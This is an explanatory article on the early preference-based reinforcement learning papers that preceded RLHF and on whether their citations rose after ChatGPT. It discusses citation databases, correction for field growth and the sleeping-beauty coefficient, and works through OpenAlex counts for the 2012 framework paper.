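# Citations to early preference-learning papers before and after ChatGPT

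## Which early papers taught machines from preferences, and how did they lead to RLHF?

In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a machine learns from judgements that one behaviour is better than another, instead of from a numerical score. A few academic groups in France, Germany and the United States developed the first methods between 2011 and 2016, mostly for small simulated robots. From 2017, industrial laboratories applied the same idea on a far larger scale under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the wider term for training a model on human judgements, usually through a second model that learns to predict them. RLHF made large language models usable as assistants, including ChatGPT. Whether this success led readers back to the early papers depends first on which papers count as early and how similar they are to the laboratories' later work.

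### Rewards, and why a designer might do without them

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent, say a robot, that acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and ends up in a new state. In the ordinary setting it also receives a reward, a number that measures how good the state is. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that one run of the policy produces. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest return, which is the expected sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

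J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

Reinforcement learning depends on the reward function r, which somebody has to write. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) complained in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that in robotics this function often consists of several terms that an expert tunes by hand. In medicine, the designer of a treatment policy must put a number on a patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) called such a number fairly arbitrary in *Programming by Feedback* and added that only trial and error reveals its effect on the policy.

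One way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. But the expert must be able to do the task, or something close to it. Akrour and colleagues ordered the options by how much they require of the expert, from most to least: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. But a ranking conveys only about one bit of information, so the learner has to learn a great deal from very few rankings.

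### The loop of 2011

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) proposed a way to learn from preferences in swarm robotics, where the expert can hardly act as one small robot among many and often does not know in advance what each should do. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks it against earlier demonstrations. An algorithm fits an estimate of policy value to the ranking. The robot then searches on its own for a policy that does well on the estimate, demonstrates it, and the cycle repeats.

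The estimate needs something measurable to work on. Akrour and colleagues grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each policy by a vector μ, the fraction of time it spent in each cluster. The estimated value is a weighted sum, J(μ) = ⟨w, μ⟩. The weights w come from a ranking version of the support vector machine, a standard learning method. For every pair in which the expert prefers policy i to policy j, it imposes the condition

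⟨w, μᵢ⟩ − ⟨w, μⱼ⟩ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

and it looks for small weights that keep the total of the violations ξ low. New policies come from an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to the weights of a small neural network and keeps the best candidate. A bonus for differing from policies already shown stops the search from settling too early.

In a maze test, the robot reached the target after an average of 39 demonstrations over 41 runs. The same kind of search needed 140 when it used the expert's preferences to judge every candidate directly, without the learned estimate. This gap is the paper's most interesting result because it isolates the effect of the part that RLHF kept, which is a learned stand-in for the expert that discards poor candidates before anyone has to look at them. However, a fixed rule supplied the preferences, favouring whichever policy came closer to the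 goal or got there sooner, so the test did not measure human teaching. On a toy grid of sixteen squares, a search for novelty alone beat the method, finding an optimal policy at about the 20th step, compared with the 30th.

### Eight papers from three circles

Akrour and colleagues presented this work at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in Athens in September 2011. A German group brought a preference-based method of its own to the same meeting. With six successors, these two make up the early papers:

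- 2011, Paris (Inria, CNRS and Université Paris-Sud). Akrour and colleagues learned an estimate of a policy's value from rankings of whole demonstrations.
- 2011, Marburg and Darmstadt. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, trained an agent to rank its available actions from most to least promising.
- 2012, Paris. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a criterion for choosing the next demonstration, so that the expert has fewer to rank.
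- 2012, Marburg and Darmstadt. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a formal framework, in which some pairs of policies may have no ranking at all.
- 2012, Oregon State University. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, inferred a target policy from comparisons of short snippets of behaviour.
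- 2014, Paris. *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour and colleagues, built in a model of the user's mistakes.
- 2014, Eyke Hüllermeier's group and co-authors. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evolved policies using nothing but pairwise comparisons of their runs.
- 2016, Darmstadt. Wirth and colleagues learned a reward from preferences without needing a model of how the environment behaves.

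Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag co-wrote three of the eight papers, and Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier or both co-wrote four. Only the Oregon paper comes from outside these two European groups. Citations to these papers are easy to miscount. The 2012 framework paper is the journal successor to the 2011 conference paper by Cheng and colleagues and appeared in a special issue of selected papers from that conference, so a later author who needs one reference could reasonably cite either. Two of the eight titles begin with *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The bibliographic database DBLP lists Schoenauer first on *Programming by Feedback*, but the paper itself lists Akrour first.

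The groups disagreed about whether to show the expert complete runs or short snippets. The Paris method used complete runs. Wilson and colleagues objected that pairs of short snippets are easier for an expert to assess. Their snippets lasted ten time steps, or 300 (a few seconds of riding) in a bicycle simulator. Akrour and colleagues replied in 2014 that snippets work only if someone already knows which starting states are worth inspecting, though they conceded that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. The laboratories later used snippets.

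The results suggested that these methods could learn from little human feedback. In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues tested their method on two standard problems, a car that must climb out of a valley and a simulated cancer treatment. After 15 rankings, the method caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had a full expert demonstration from the start. Akrour's 2014 version balanced a pole on a cart after two interactions on average, whereas the Oregon method had taken about 15. The 2014 version also taught Nao, a humanoid robot, to reach a target posture in 10 interactions when the problem had 13 states and in 24 when it had 20 states.

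Few of these experiments used real people. Wilson and colleagues wrote an automated expert that compared each snippet with a hand-designed target policy. Akrour and colleagues simulated the expert in *APRIL* to make the experiments reproducible, and Wirth and colleagues computed preferences from a hidden sum of rewards. *Programming by Feedback* came closest to testing a fallible teacher, though a simulated one. When the algorithm's estimate of the user's competence was too low, the simulated user made more mistakes, because the algorithm learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. The early papers thus made a fair case that the mathematics worked on small problems, but they barely addressed whether people would supply usable preferences by the thousand.

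### How the field saw itself in 2013

Midway through this period, two of the Darmstadt researchers, Wirth and Fürnkranz, wrote a preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which opened by saying that PbRL had "gained significant popularity over the years". The claim deserves some caution because the survey gave no figures for it, the oldest PbRL methods it covered were two years old, and three of the five algorithms it described came from their own circle at Darmstadt and Marburg. The survey appeared at an ECML/PKDD workshop, *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback*, on 23 September 2013. Popularity here probably meant that a recognisable community had formed, large enough to fill a day's programme.

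In the same survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz found no common definition of a preference. They proposed defining it as a relation between two sequences of states and actions, which covers comparisons of single actions, states and whole trajectories. They sorted the algorithms by what each one learns. Value-based methods fit a utility function, a numerical score for behaviour, and derive the policy from it. Relation-based methods compare policies directly without computing a score. They considered the value-based approach predominant, and RLHF belongs to that branch.

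They also noticed that the value-based problem could be split into modules. Once an algorithm had learned a utility function from preferences, existing reinforcement learning methods could find a good policy for it. Four years later, the laboratories adopted nearly the same design, with a much stronger version of each module.

Not everyone used the Darmstadt name for the field, "preference-based reinforcement learning", so a search for that term alone would miss some of the people who used these methods. In their 2014 conference poster, Akrour and colleagues described three ages of programming: formal specifications in the 1970s, learning from examples in the 1990s, and then interactive learning and optimisation, where they placed their own work. They listed the Oregon paper beside work on visual rendering and information retrieval. A reader around 2014 could have classified these methods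 under several headings.

### Neighbouring works outside the set

Four other works are similar enough to compare, though none belongs among the eight. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The system learns to predict those signals, and it spreads the credit for each one over the last few actions to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It learns a reward function from a person's evaluations of one behaviour at a time, rather than from comparisons between two.

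Dueling bandits, from Yue and Joachims in the same year, do learn from comparisons. For instance, a search engine can compare its current ranking rule with a slightly altered one and keep whichever users prefer. But no choice changes the state in which the next one is made, so there is no trajectory to judge and no policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 is a statistical tool for converting pairwise choices into scores. Researchers in many fields use it, so a citation to it is weak evidence of interest in PbRL. The last of the four, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, brought the Paris and Darmstadt authors together. It appeared in December 2017, after the 2016 cut-off and six months after the paper that introduced the idea to the laboratories.

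### From video clips to ChatGPT

That paper came from OpenAI and DeepMind in June 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the loop, with an acknowledgement to the Paris and Oregon groups, and replaced most of its parts. Deep neural networks took over from the weighted sum of hand-chosen features. The expert became a contractor who watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better, usually within five seconds. The fit used the Bradley-Terry formula. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

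P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' scores predicting who wins.

Human comparisons of short clips were enough to learn most of a range of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without access to the true reward, using between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. Much of the saving in human time came from keeping the clips short. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris experiments in less than ten times the human time. They also collected comparisons from people who knew nothing about the algorithm, which the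 early papers had mostly not done.

The same scheme carries over to language models, with the language model as the policy and its answers to users' requests as the behaviour being judged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in three stages. Contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would approve of an output. In the last stage, the language model answered some 31,000 requests that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward model therefore has the same role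 as the value estimate in the 2011 maze, replacing the expert's judgement in far more cases than any expert could assess. One difference is that InstructGPT relied little on repeated rounds of feedback. Ouyang and colleagues note that the stages can be repeated, but most of their comparisons came from the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, on 30 November 2022. Nearly all papers dated 2022 were finished before then, so 2023 is the first year its effect on citations could show.

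## How can a citation surge be told apart from the growth of a field?

A citation surge is a rise in a paper's yearly citations beyond what its earlier trend and the growth of its field would predict. Machine-learning publishing grew so fast in the years around ChatGPT's release that almost any paper that was still being read could have gained citations. Finding a surge in the early papers therefore requires a reliable count for each year and an estimate of the count expected from trend and field growth alone.

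### How databases count citations

A citation database counts citations using the reference lists of the papers it holds. Software tries to match each reference to the record of an older work, either by title, authors and year or by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for many papers. Each match counts as one citation in the year of the citing paper, and the yearly totals form the older paper's citation trajectory. The database misses a citation if it lacks the citing paper, holds it without its reference list, or fails to match the reference.

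Most RLHF work appears in preprints and conference papers, and databases differ considerably in how they cover these. Crossref, a nonprofit that registers DOIs and stores the reference lists publishers send it, is the least suitable. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, found that about 260,000 of some 320,000 open-access conference papers in DBLP had no DOI. Preprints on arXiv, the server where many machine-learning papers first appear, get their DOIs from another registry, DataCite. Crossref also does not check the reference lists it receives. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe a case in which at least 9% of the references registered for three journals did not appear in the articles.

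OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022, combines Crossref and DataCite with data from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older index. It covers preprints and conference papers, but its reference lists have gaps. Borrego and Urbano found no references in 64% of its 271.3 million records, but this overstates the problem because the records include library guides, journal covers and other items that may never have had references. In a fairer comparison, they looked at 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex shares with the two main commercial databases. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these, about a fifth fewer than either competitor.

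In December 2021, Microsoft discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph, which had recorded citations for papers without DOIs. OpenAlex may therefore have missed more conference citations from 2022 onwards, which would make its counts for the years after ChatGPT too low. OpenAlex also fills old gaps over time, so its counts are hard to interpret without the date of the search. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) reports that OpenAlex gained at least 151 million references, an increase of 7.61%, between snapshots of 25 April and 30 May 2024.

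Semantic Scholar, run by the Allen Institute for AI, uses machine learning to extract information from papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) looked up the titles of 60,406 papers from the official proceedings of seven AI conferences and found 99.3% of them in Semantic Scholar. Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, instead searched by conference and year. Across four large conferences, the results omitted 21,053 papers and included 19,822 records that did not belong, such as workshop papers and duplicates. Semantic Scholar probably holds nearly all the papers but labels many with the wrong venue. That would make it a good source for counting one paper's citations but not for measuring the size of a field.

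Google Scholar searches the full text of documents across the web. It has the widest coverage of the four but less control over the quality of its sources. It offers no official interface for downloading data, so its counts are hard to reproduce.

Citation counts for the same paper can differ greatly between databases. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, had 206,819 citations on Google Scholar and 6,466 on OpenAlex. The gap arose partly because OpenAlex kept different versions of the paper as separate records. Counts for older work also differ. In snapshots from 2024, one site listed 722 citations for Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and another listed 1,992.

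Databases often disagree on citation counts, even in a field with a more conventional publishing culture. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a higher count in OpenAlex than in Crossref for about 59% of papers, a lower one for 7% and the same for 25%. A citation trajectory should therefore come from a single database. A constant undercount doesn't distort comparisons between years, but switching sources partway through could create a false surge or hide a real one.

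### Errors in the records

Some records of the early papers contain obvious mistakes. OpenAlex uses a model to assign each work up to three topics, and it gave the 2012 framework paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues a secondary topic in receptor signalling, a subject in cell biology. The error does not change the paper's citation count, but it would mislead anyone who used topics to decide which papers belong to the field.

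OpenAlex also dates one citation of the 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues to 2013. The citing authors might have seen a manuscript before publication, or the software might have matched a citation of a related paper to this one. A wrong date is just as likely. According to its documentation, OpenAlex takes a work's year from its main version, usually the published one, even if another version appeared in an earlier year.

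The ready-made yearly totals in OpenAlex also go back only ten years and leave out years without citations. For a paper from 2011, a search in 2026 therefore misses the first years, and getting the full citation history requires downloading the list of citing works and counting them by year. With eight papers, checking that list by hand is feasible, and it is worth doing because some of the titles are so similar.

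### Comparing the years before and after

The simplest test compares average yearly citations before and after ChatGPT. If a paper received m citations in the earlier period and n in a later period of the same length, the ratio n/m measures the change. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so the ratio needs an uncertainty range. If citations arrive independently of one another, an approximate 95% range runs from (n/m)/k to (n/m)·k, where

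k = exp( 1.96 · √(1/m + 1/n) ).

Suppose a paper had 24 citations in three years and 36 in the next three. The ratio is 1.5, but the range of uncertainty runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so the increase may be due to chance. With 240 and 360 citations, the range narrows to between 1.3 and 1.8, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The uncertainty is somewhat larger in both cases because citations tend to cluster, as when one research group cites the same paper in five articles.

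An average over 2019 to 2021, with 2022 shown separately, is a safer "before" baseline than 2022 alone, even though ChatGPT did not appear until late that year. OpenAI had published InstructGPT in March 2022, so interest in RLHF was probably rising already. The loss of Microsoft's index may also have distorted the 2022 figures, and any single year is noisy for a paper with few citations.

Publication lag also makes it harder to separate citations made before ChatGPT from those made after. A paper written in early 2023 may not appear in conference proceedings until the end of that year or the next, so some of ChatGPT's effect shows up late. If a preprint came out in autumn 2022 and a conference published it in 2023, OpenAlex will usually count the citations it makes under 2023, even though it was written before ChatGPT existed.

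Citation data for the most recent years are always incomplete. Ratul and colleagues attributed the extreme numbers of missing papers for 2024 and 2025 to slow indexing. *IdeaTaste* (November 2026) reports that every index lags on recent preprints and that a small share of papers still lacked a usable reference list. An apparent fall in a paper's citations in 2025 or 2026 may therefore disappear once the databases catch up.

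### Correcting for the growth of the field

A before-and-after ratio can show that citations rose, but the whole field may have risen with them. The usual correction is the citation share,

s_t = c_t / N_t,

where c_t is the number of citations a paper receives in year t and N_t is the number of papers that the field publishes in that year.

In machine learning, the correction for field growth is very large. Ratul and colleagues report that NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted 207 papers in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025. Its 2017 proceedings contain about 680 papers, so the conference grew about 8.5-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 31% a year. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, counted about 3,000 preprints in four AI categories of arXiv in 2013 and 37,626 in 2022, an increase of 32% a year. A paper with 10 citations in 2017 would have needed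 about 85 in 2025 to keep its share of a field growing as fast as NeurIPS.

The result depends on how the field is defined. Nguyen and Eger used four arXiv categories, whereas *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts eleven as machine learning, including robotics and human-computer interaction. The wider definition suits the early papers better because many of them concerned robots. But RLHF also grew rapidly within machine learning. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, searched Google Scholar for papers containing the exact phrase "reward model" and found exponential growth. An early paper's citations could therefore grow as fast as machine learning as a whole while a shrinking share of the papers most similar to it cite it.

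Citation share doesn't adjust for the length of reference lists, so if authors start citing more works per paper, the average share rises without any change in interest. If N_t comes from complete conference proceedings while c_t comes from a database that lags, the share will seem to fall in recent years. Taking both numbers from the same database on the same day reduces that second risk.

### How quickly AI researchers stop citing older work

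The growth of the field would by itself raise citations to the early papers, but age tends to reduce a paper's citations, and several studies have measured how strongly. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) traced the citations of 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, from 1990 to 2021. It used the term "citational amnesia" for the tendency to under-cite good work that is more than a few years old.

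Nguyen and Eger tested whether language researchers were unusual in this. They examined the references of about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 subject categories from 2013 to 2022. The average age of a reference fell from 10.9 years to 7.6 in machine-learning papers and from 10.9 to 6.2 in language processing. Over the same period, it rose from 13.0 to 14.2 years in data structures and algorithms, a slower-moving part of computer science. They attributed the declines to rapid progress, since a fast-moving field produces many new papers to cite and its old results become obsolete sooner.

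In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disputed that explanation. Using samples from OpenAlex that covered 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, they found that the citing of older work had fallen 12.8% from its peak in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, and had also fallen in many other fields. To test whether growth was the cause, they divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the decline in language processing was still 10.4%. This adjustment is rough because it does not model how many recent papers an author has to choose from, so it hardly rules out growth. Both studies found a decline, which matters more for the early papers than its cause.

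The pattern also appears in the literature closest to RLHF. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that references in industry-funded papers became steadily more recent between 2018 and 2022. According to Gehrmann, papers on reward models from 2025 cite work that is 3.6 years old on average, and 62.2% of their citations go to papers less than two years old, so a reference to a robotics paper from 2011 is rare among them.

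Nguyen and Eger found that works at least ten years old made up 14% of references in language processing papers in 2013 and less than 4% in 2022, while the number of papers rose almost 32-fold. If reference lists stayed the same length, old works as a group received up to nine times as many citations in 2022 as in 2013, although those citations were spread over more works. So a paper from 2011 could gain citations every year even as papers of its age made up a shrinking share of references. A rising count is therefore weak evidence of rediscovery, and a paper that kept a steady share of citations in its second decade would already be doing well.

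### Comparison with control papers

Growth, forgetting and database errors are hard to model separately, but a comparison with control papers can correct for much of their effect at once. For each early paper, one picks several others from the same year and subfield with similar citation trajectories up to 2021, then divides the early paper's before-and-after citation ratio by theirs. If the early paper's citations doubled while those of the controls rose by half, the relative gain is 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33.

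The controls should be about the same age as the preference-learning papers because citation habits have changed. Li and colleagues found that highly cited AI papers took an average of 1,100 days to reach 100 citations around 2010 and 800 days by 2019. The controls should also have a similar number of previous citations. *Keeping Score* (2025), a study of research on human-computer interaction, points out that well-cited papers attract further citations because they are more visible. Other reinforcement learning papers from the 2011 ECML PKDD proceedings would be reasonable candidates. TAMER and the dueling-bandit papers would be poor controls because the success of RLHF may have brought them new readers too, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

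Controls also help account for citations written by language models, which were rare before 2022. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the works cited by six models with those cited by human authors and found that the models favoured older work. This tendency remained when the comparison covered only cited works from before 2024, so the models' ignorance of recent papers does not fully explain it. If many researchers let a model suggest references, old papers of every kind could gain citations after 2022 without renewed interest in their contents. Control papers of the same age should gain about equally, whereas neither the before-and-after ratio nor the citation share would reveal the problem.

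### The beauty coefficient

Bibliometricians call a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular a "sleeping beauty". Earlier studies identified these papers using arbitrary thresholds for how long the neglect lasted and how many citations followed. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient B.

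Let c_t be the citations a paper receives at age t, and let t_m be the age at which its yearly citations peak. One draws a straight line from the count in the year of publication, c_0, to the count in the peak year, c_m. At age t the height of the line is

ℓ_t = c_0 + t · (c_m − c_0) / t_m.

A paper whose citations grew evenly would follow this line, and a neglected paper stays below it until shortly before the peak. The coefficient adds up the gaps, each divided by that year's count, or by 1 if the count is zero:

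B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m.

The division gives more weight to a gap in a year with few citations. An invented paper that peaks at age five shows the arithmetic:

| Age | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap ÷ citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

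The last column sums to B = 5.33. Linear growth gives B = 0, and a paper that gains most of its citations early can have a negative value. Ke and colleagues also define an awakening year, when the count is farthest from the line. Here it is age four, just before the jump.

They computed B for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences that had at least one citation. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. The most extreme case was a 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, with B = 11,600 and an awakening in 2002. The top 1% of papers had a B of about 33 or more. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest values, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A revival of the early robotics papers might therefore show up first in citations from language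 researchers.

The coefficient has limits that matter for papers this young. Ke and colleagues warn that comparing disciplines, or papers of different ages, may be unfair. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes that users must also choose their own cut-off for a sleeping beauty. If a paper's citations are still rising, its peak is the latest complete year, so B will change with the next update.

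The coefficient also does not correct for the growth of a field. If a paper keeps the same citation share for twelve years while its field grows by 31% a year, its yearly citations follow an upward curve that stays below the straight line. The formula then gives B ≈ 15, with an awakening at age seven, although only the field has changed. One remedy is to multiply each year's count by N_0/N_t, the size of the field in the publication year divided by its size in year t, before applying the formula. The same paper then has a flat trajectory and B = 0.

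## Did citations to the early papers rise after ChatGPT?

Citations did not rise after ChatGPT for the one early paper with a long yearly record, the 2012 framework paper by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues. A second paper has a shorter record, with too few citations to show whether they rose. Searches found no yearly counts for the other six papers, which include all the work from Paris and Oregon, so the answer for the group is much less certain.

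### The record of the 2012 framework paper

OpenAlex listed 120 citations for the framework paper in a record updated in April 2026. All but one fall in the years 2012 to 2025:

| Year | Citations | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 2019 | 11 |
| 2013 | 9 | 2020 | 11 |
| 2014 | 6 | 2021 | 12 |
| 2015 | 6 | 2022 | 7 |
| 2016 | 7 | 2023 | 7 |
| 2017 | 5 | 2024 | 14 |
| 2018 | 13 | 2025 | 10 |

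These counts come from OpenAlex. The means, ratios, ranges and coefficients that follow are new calculations based on them.

From 2018 to 2022 the paper received 54 citations, or 10.8 a year. From 2023 to 2025 it received 31, or 10.3 a year. The ratio of the yearly means is 0.96, and if citations arrive independently of one another, its uncertainty factor is

k = exp( 1.96 · √(1/54 + 1/31) ) ≈ 1.56.

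Dividing and multiplying 0.96 by k gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.5, so a doubling is unlikely. A doubling would have meant about 65 citations in the three years after ChatGPT, more than twice the actual number. A rise would have ruled out "no change" only if the later count had reached 48, or 16 a year. This test can therefore detect an increase of about 50% but would probably miss one of 20%.

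The range assumes that citations are independent, and clustering would widen it. If citations arrived at random at a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts would be about equal to their mean. From 2018 to 2025 the mean is 10.6 and the variance is 6.6, so there is no sign of clustering, though eight years is a small sample. Even if the true variance were twice the mean, the range would be 0.5 to 1.8, which still excludes a doubling.

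The count for 2025 will probably grow as OpenAlex indexes more recent papers. But it would have to grow from 10 to about 44 for the yearly mean for 2023 to 2025 to be double the earlier mean.

### How the choice of years changes the result

The paper's citations doubled from 7 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, to 14 in 2024, its highest count in any year. This is not good evidence of a surge, because the uncertainty range for a ratio of two such small numbers runs from 0.8 to 5.0, and 2022 was an unusually low year to start from.

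Other reasonable choices give nearly the same answer as the main test. With 2019 to 2021 as the baseline, the ratio is 0.91 (range 0.6 to 1.5). Also leaving out 2023, to allow for publication lag, gives 1.06 (range 0.6 to 1.8).

The paper received 31 citations from 2023 to 2025, slightly fewer than the 34 expected from its earlier trend. That estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the yearly counts from 2013 to 2022, which rises by about 0.4 citations a year.

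### The rise that came before ChatGPT

Citations in the table rose in 2018, five years too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. The yearly mean was 6.6 from 2013 to 2017 and 10.8 from 2018 to 2022, a ratio of 1.64 with a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.5. The change looks abrupt, from 5 citations in 2017 to 13 in 2018.

The June 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues is the obvious candidate for a cause, since researchers who read it and looked for the origins of the idea would have begun publishing in 2018. Timing alone doesn't prove this, however. The survey of PbRL by Wirth and colleagues appeared in December 2017 and could also have led readers to the framework paper. Many new researchers were also entering reinforcement learning in those years, and some would have found the framework paper on their own.

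The statistical evidence for the step is also weaker than it appears from the range. The range's lower end is barely above 1, and the formula assumes that the dividing year was chosen before seeing the data. There was a good reason to divide the series at 2017, but the jump in the counts also draws attention to that year. Only the list of citing papers could show whether the new citations came from people working on learning from human feedback or from elsewhere.

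### Share of a growing field

Even the 2018 step in citations doesn't count as a surge under the stricter definition, which requires a paper's citations to grow faster than its field. Machine-learning conferences and preprints both grew by a little over 30% a year in the period. The next table compares the field's size in the middle year of each period, assuming steady growth of 31% a year.

| Period | Citations per year | Field size (2015 = 1) | Citation share (2013–2017 = 100) |
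|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2018–2022 | 10.8 | 3.9 | 42 |
| 2023–2025 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 14 |

The paper's citation share fell by more than half between the first two periods and by about two-thirds between the last two. The growth rate affects the size of these declines but hardly affects their direction. Even if the true ratio after ChatGPT is 1.5, the top of the uncertainty range, growth of just over 10% a year would lower the share.

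The framework paper's citation share fell, so the paper did not become more prominent in machine learning. The fall does not show that it did badly for its age, because few papers this old keep their share.

### Was the paper a sleeping beauty?

The beauty coefficient tests a different possibility: that the paper lay neglected until the success of RLHF revived it. The line from publication to peak runs from 1 citation in 2012 to 14 in 2024, so its height after t years is

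ℓ_t = 1 + t · 13/12.

The paper's yearly citations were above this line in eight of the eleven years between the endpoints. In 2013, for example, the line was at 2.1 and the paper had 9 citations, so that year contributes (2.1 − 9)/9 ≈ −0.77 to the sum. Citations were below the line only in 2017, 2022 and 2023, which contribute about 0.28, 0.69 and 0.85. The total is B ≈ −0.8.

The top 1% in the study by Ke and colleagues began at about 33. The framework paper was therefore cited from its first full year onward, rather than neglected and then rediscovered. The year farthest from the line is 2013, when the count was well above it.

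The 2024 peak of 14 citations is only one higher than the 2018 count. If 2018 had been the peak, B would be about +0.8, which is still close to zero. Dividing each count by the field's growth since 2012, at 31% a year, moves the peak to 2013 and reduces the 14 citations of 2024 to about half a citation at the field's 2012 size.

### Two more papers from the German circle

The 2014 paper by Busa-Fekete and colleagues had 32 citations in OpenAlex's record of November 2025. It averaged 3.0 citations a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.0 in 2023 and 2024, the last complete years in that record. The ratio of 1.33 is the only one among the usable counts that suggests growth, but it is based on just 15 citations in the earlier period and 8 in the later one. Its range runs from 0.6 to 3.1, which includes both a fall of nearly half and a tripling. The paper would have needed 13 citations in 2023 and 2024,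 more than twice its earlier rate, for the test to distinguish a rise from chance.

Combining the two papers' counts helps a little, partly because a citation credited to the wrong one of these similarly titled papers doesn't change the total. Together they received 69 citations from 2018 to 2022 (13.8 a year) and 29 in 2023 and 2024 (14.5 a year). The ratio of the yearly rates is 1.05, with a range of 0.7 to 1.6. This also makes a doubling unlikely, though it is hardly an independent test because most of the citations are to the framework paper.

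Crossref lists 15 citations in total for the 2011 conference paper by Cheng and colleagues but gives no yearly counts. The total is a weak measure of interest in the paper because Crossref covers machine-learning conferences poorly and researchers may cite the 2012 journal version instead. It also isn't comparable with the framework paper's 120, which comes from a different database.

### The papers without a yearly series

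No yearly citation counts turned up for the three Paris papers, the Oregon paper, the 2016 Darmstadt paper or the 2011 paper by Cheng and colleagues, nor for two related works that would make useful comparisons: Knox and Stone's TAMER paper (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009) and the 2017 survey.

The yearly counts are not missing at random. The two papers that have them are both journal articles from the German circle, whereas Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the Paris and Oregon groups. A researcher who followed the references back from RLHF would have reached *APRIL* or the Oregon paper sooner than the framework paper. If ChatGPT caused a surge in citations to any of the eight papers, it was most likely to these conference papers, and the framework paper's flat record doesn't rule that out.

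One of the missing papers, by Wilson and colleagues in the 2012 NeurIPS proceedings, is also harder to count. Its bibliographic record lists no DOI, so Crossref cannot supply a citation count for it. The 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues, their *APRIL*, and the 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues all have DOIs.

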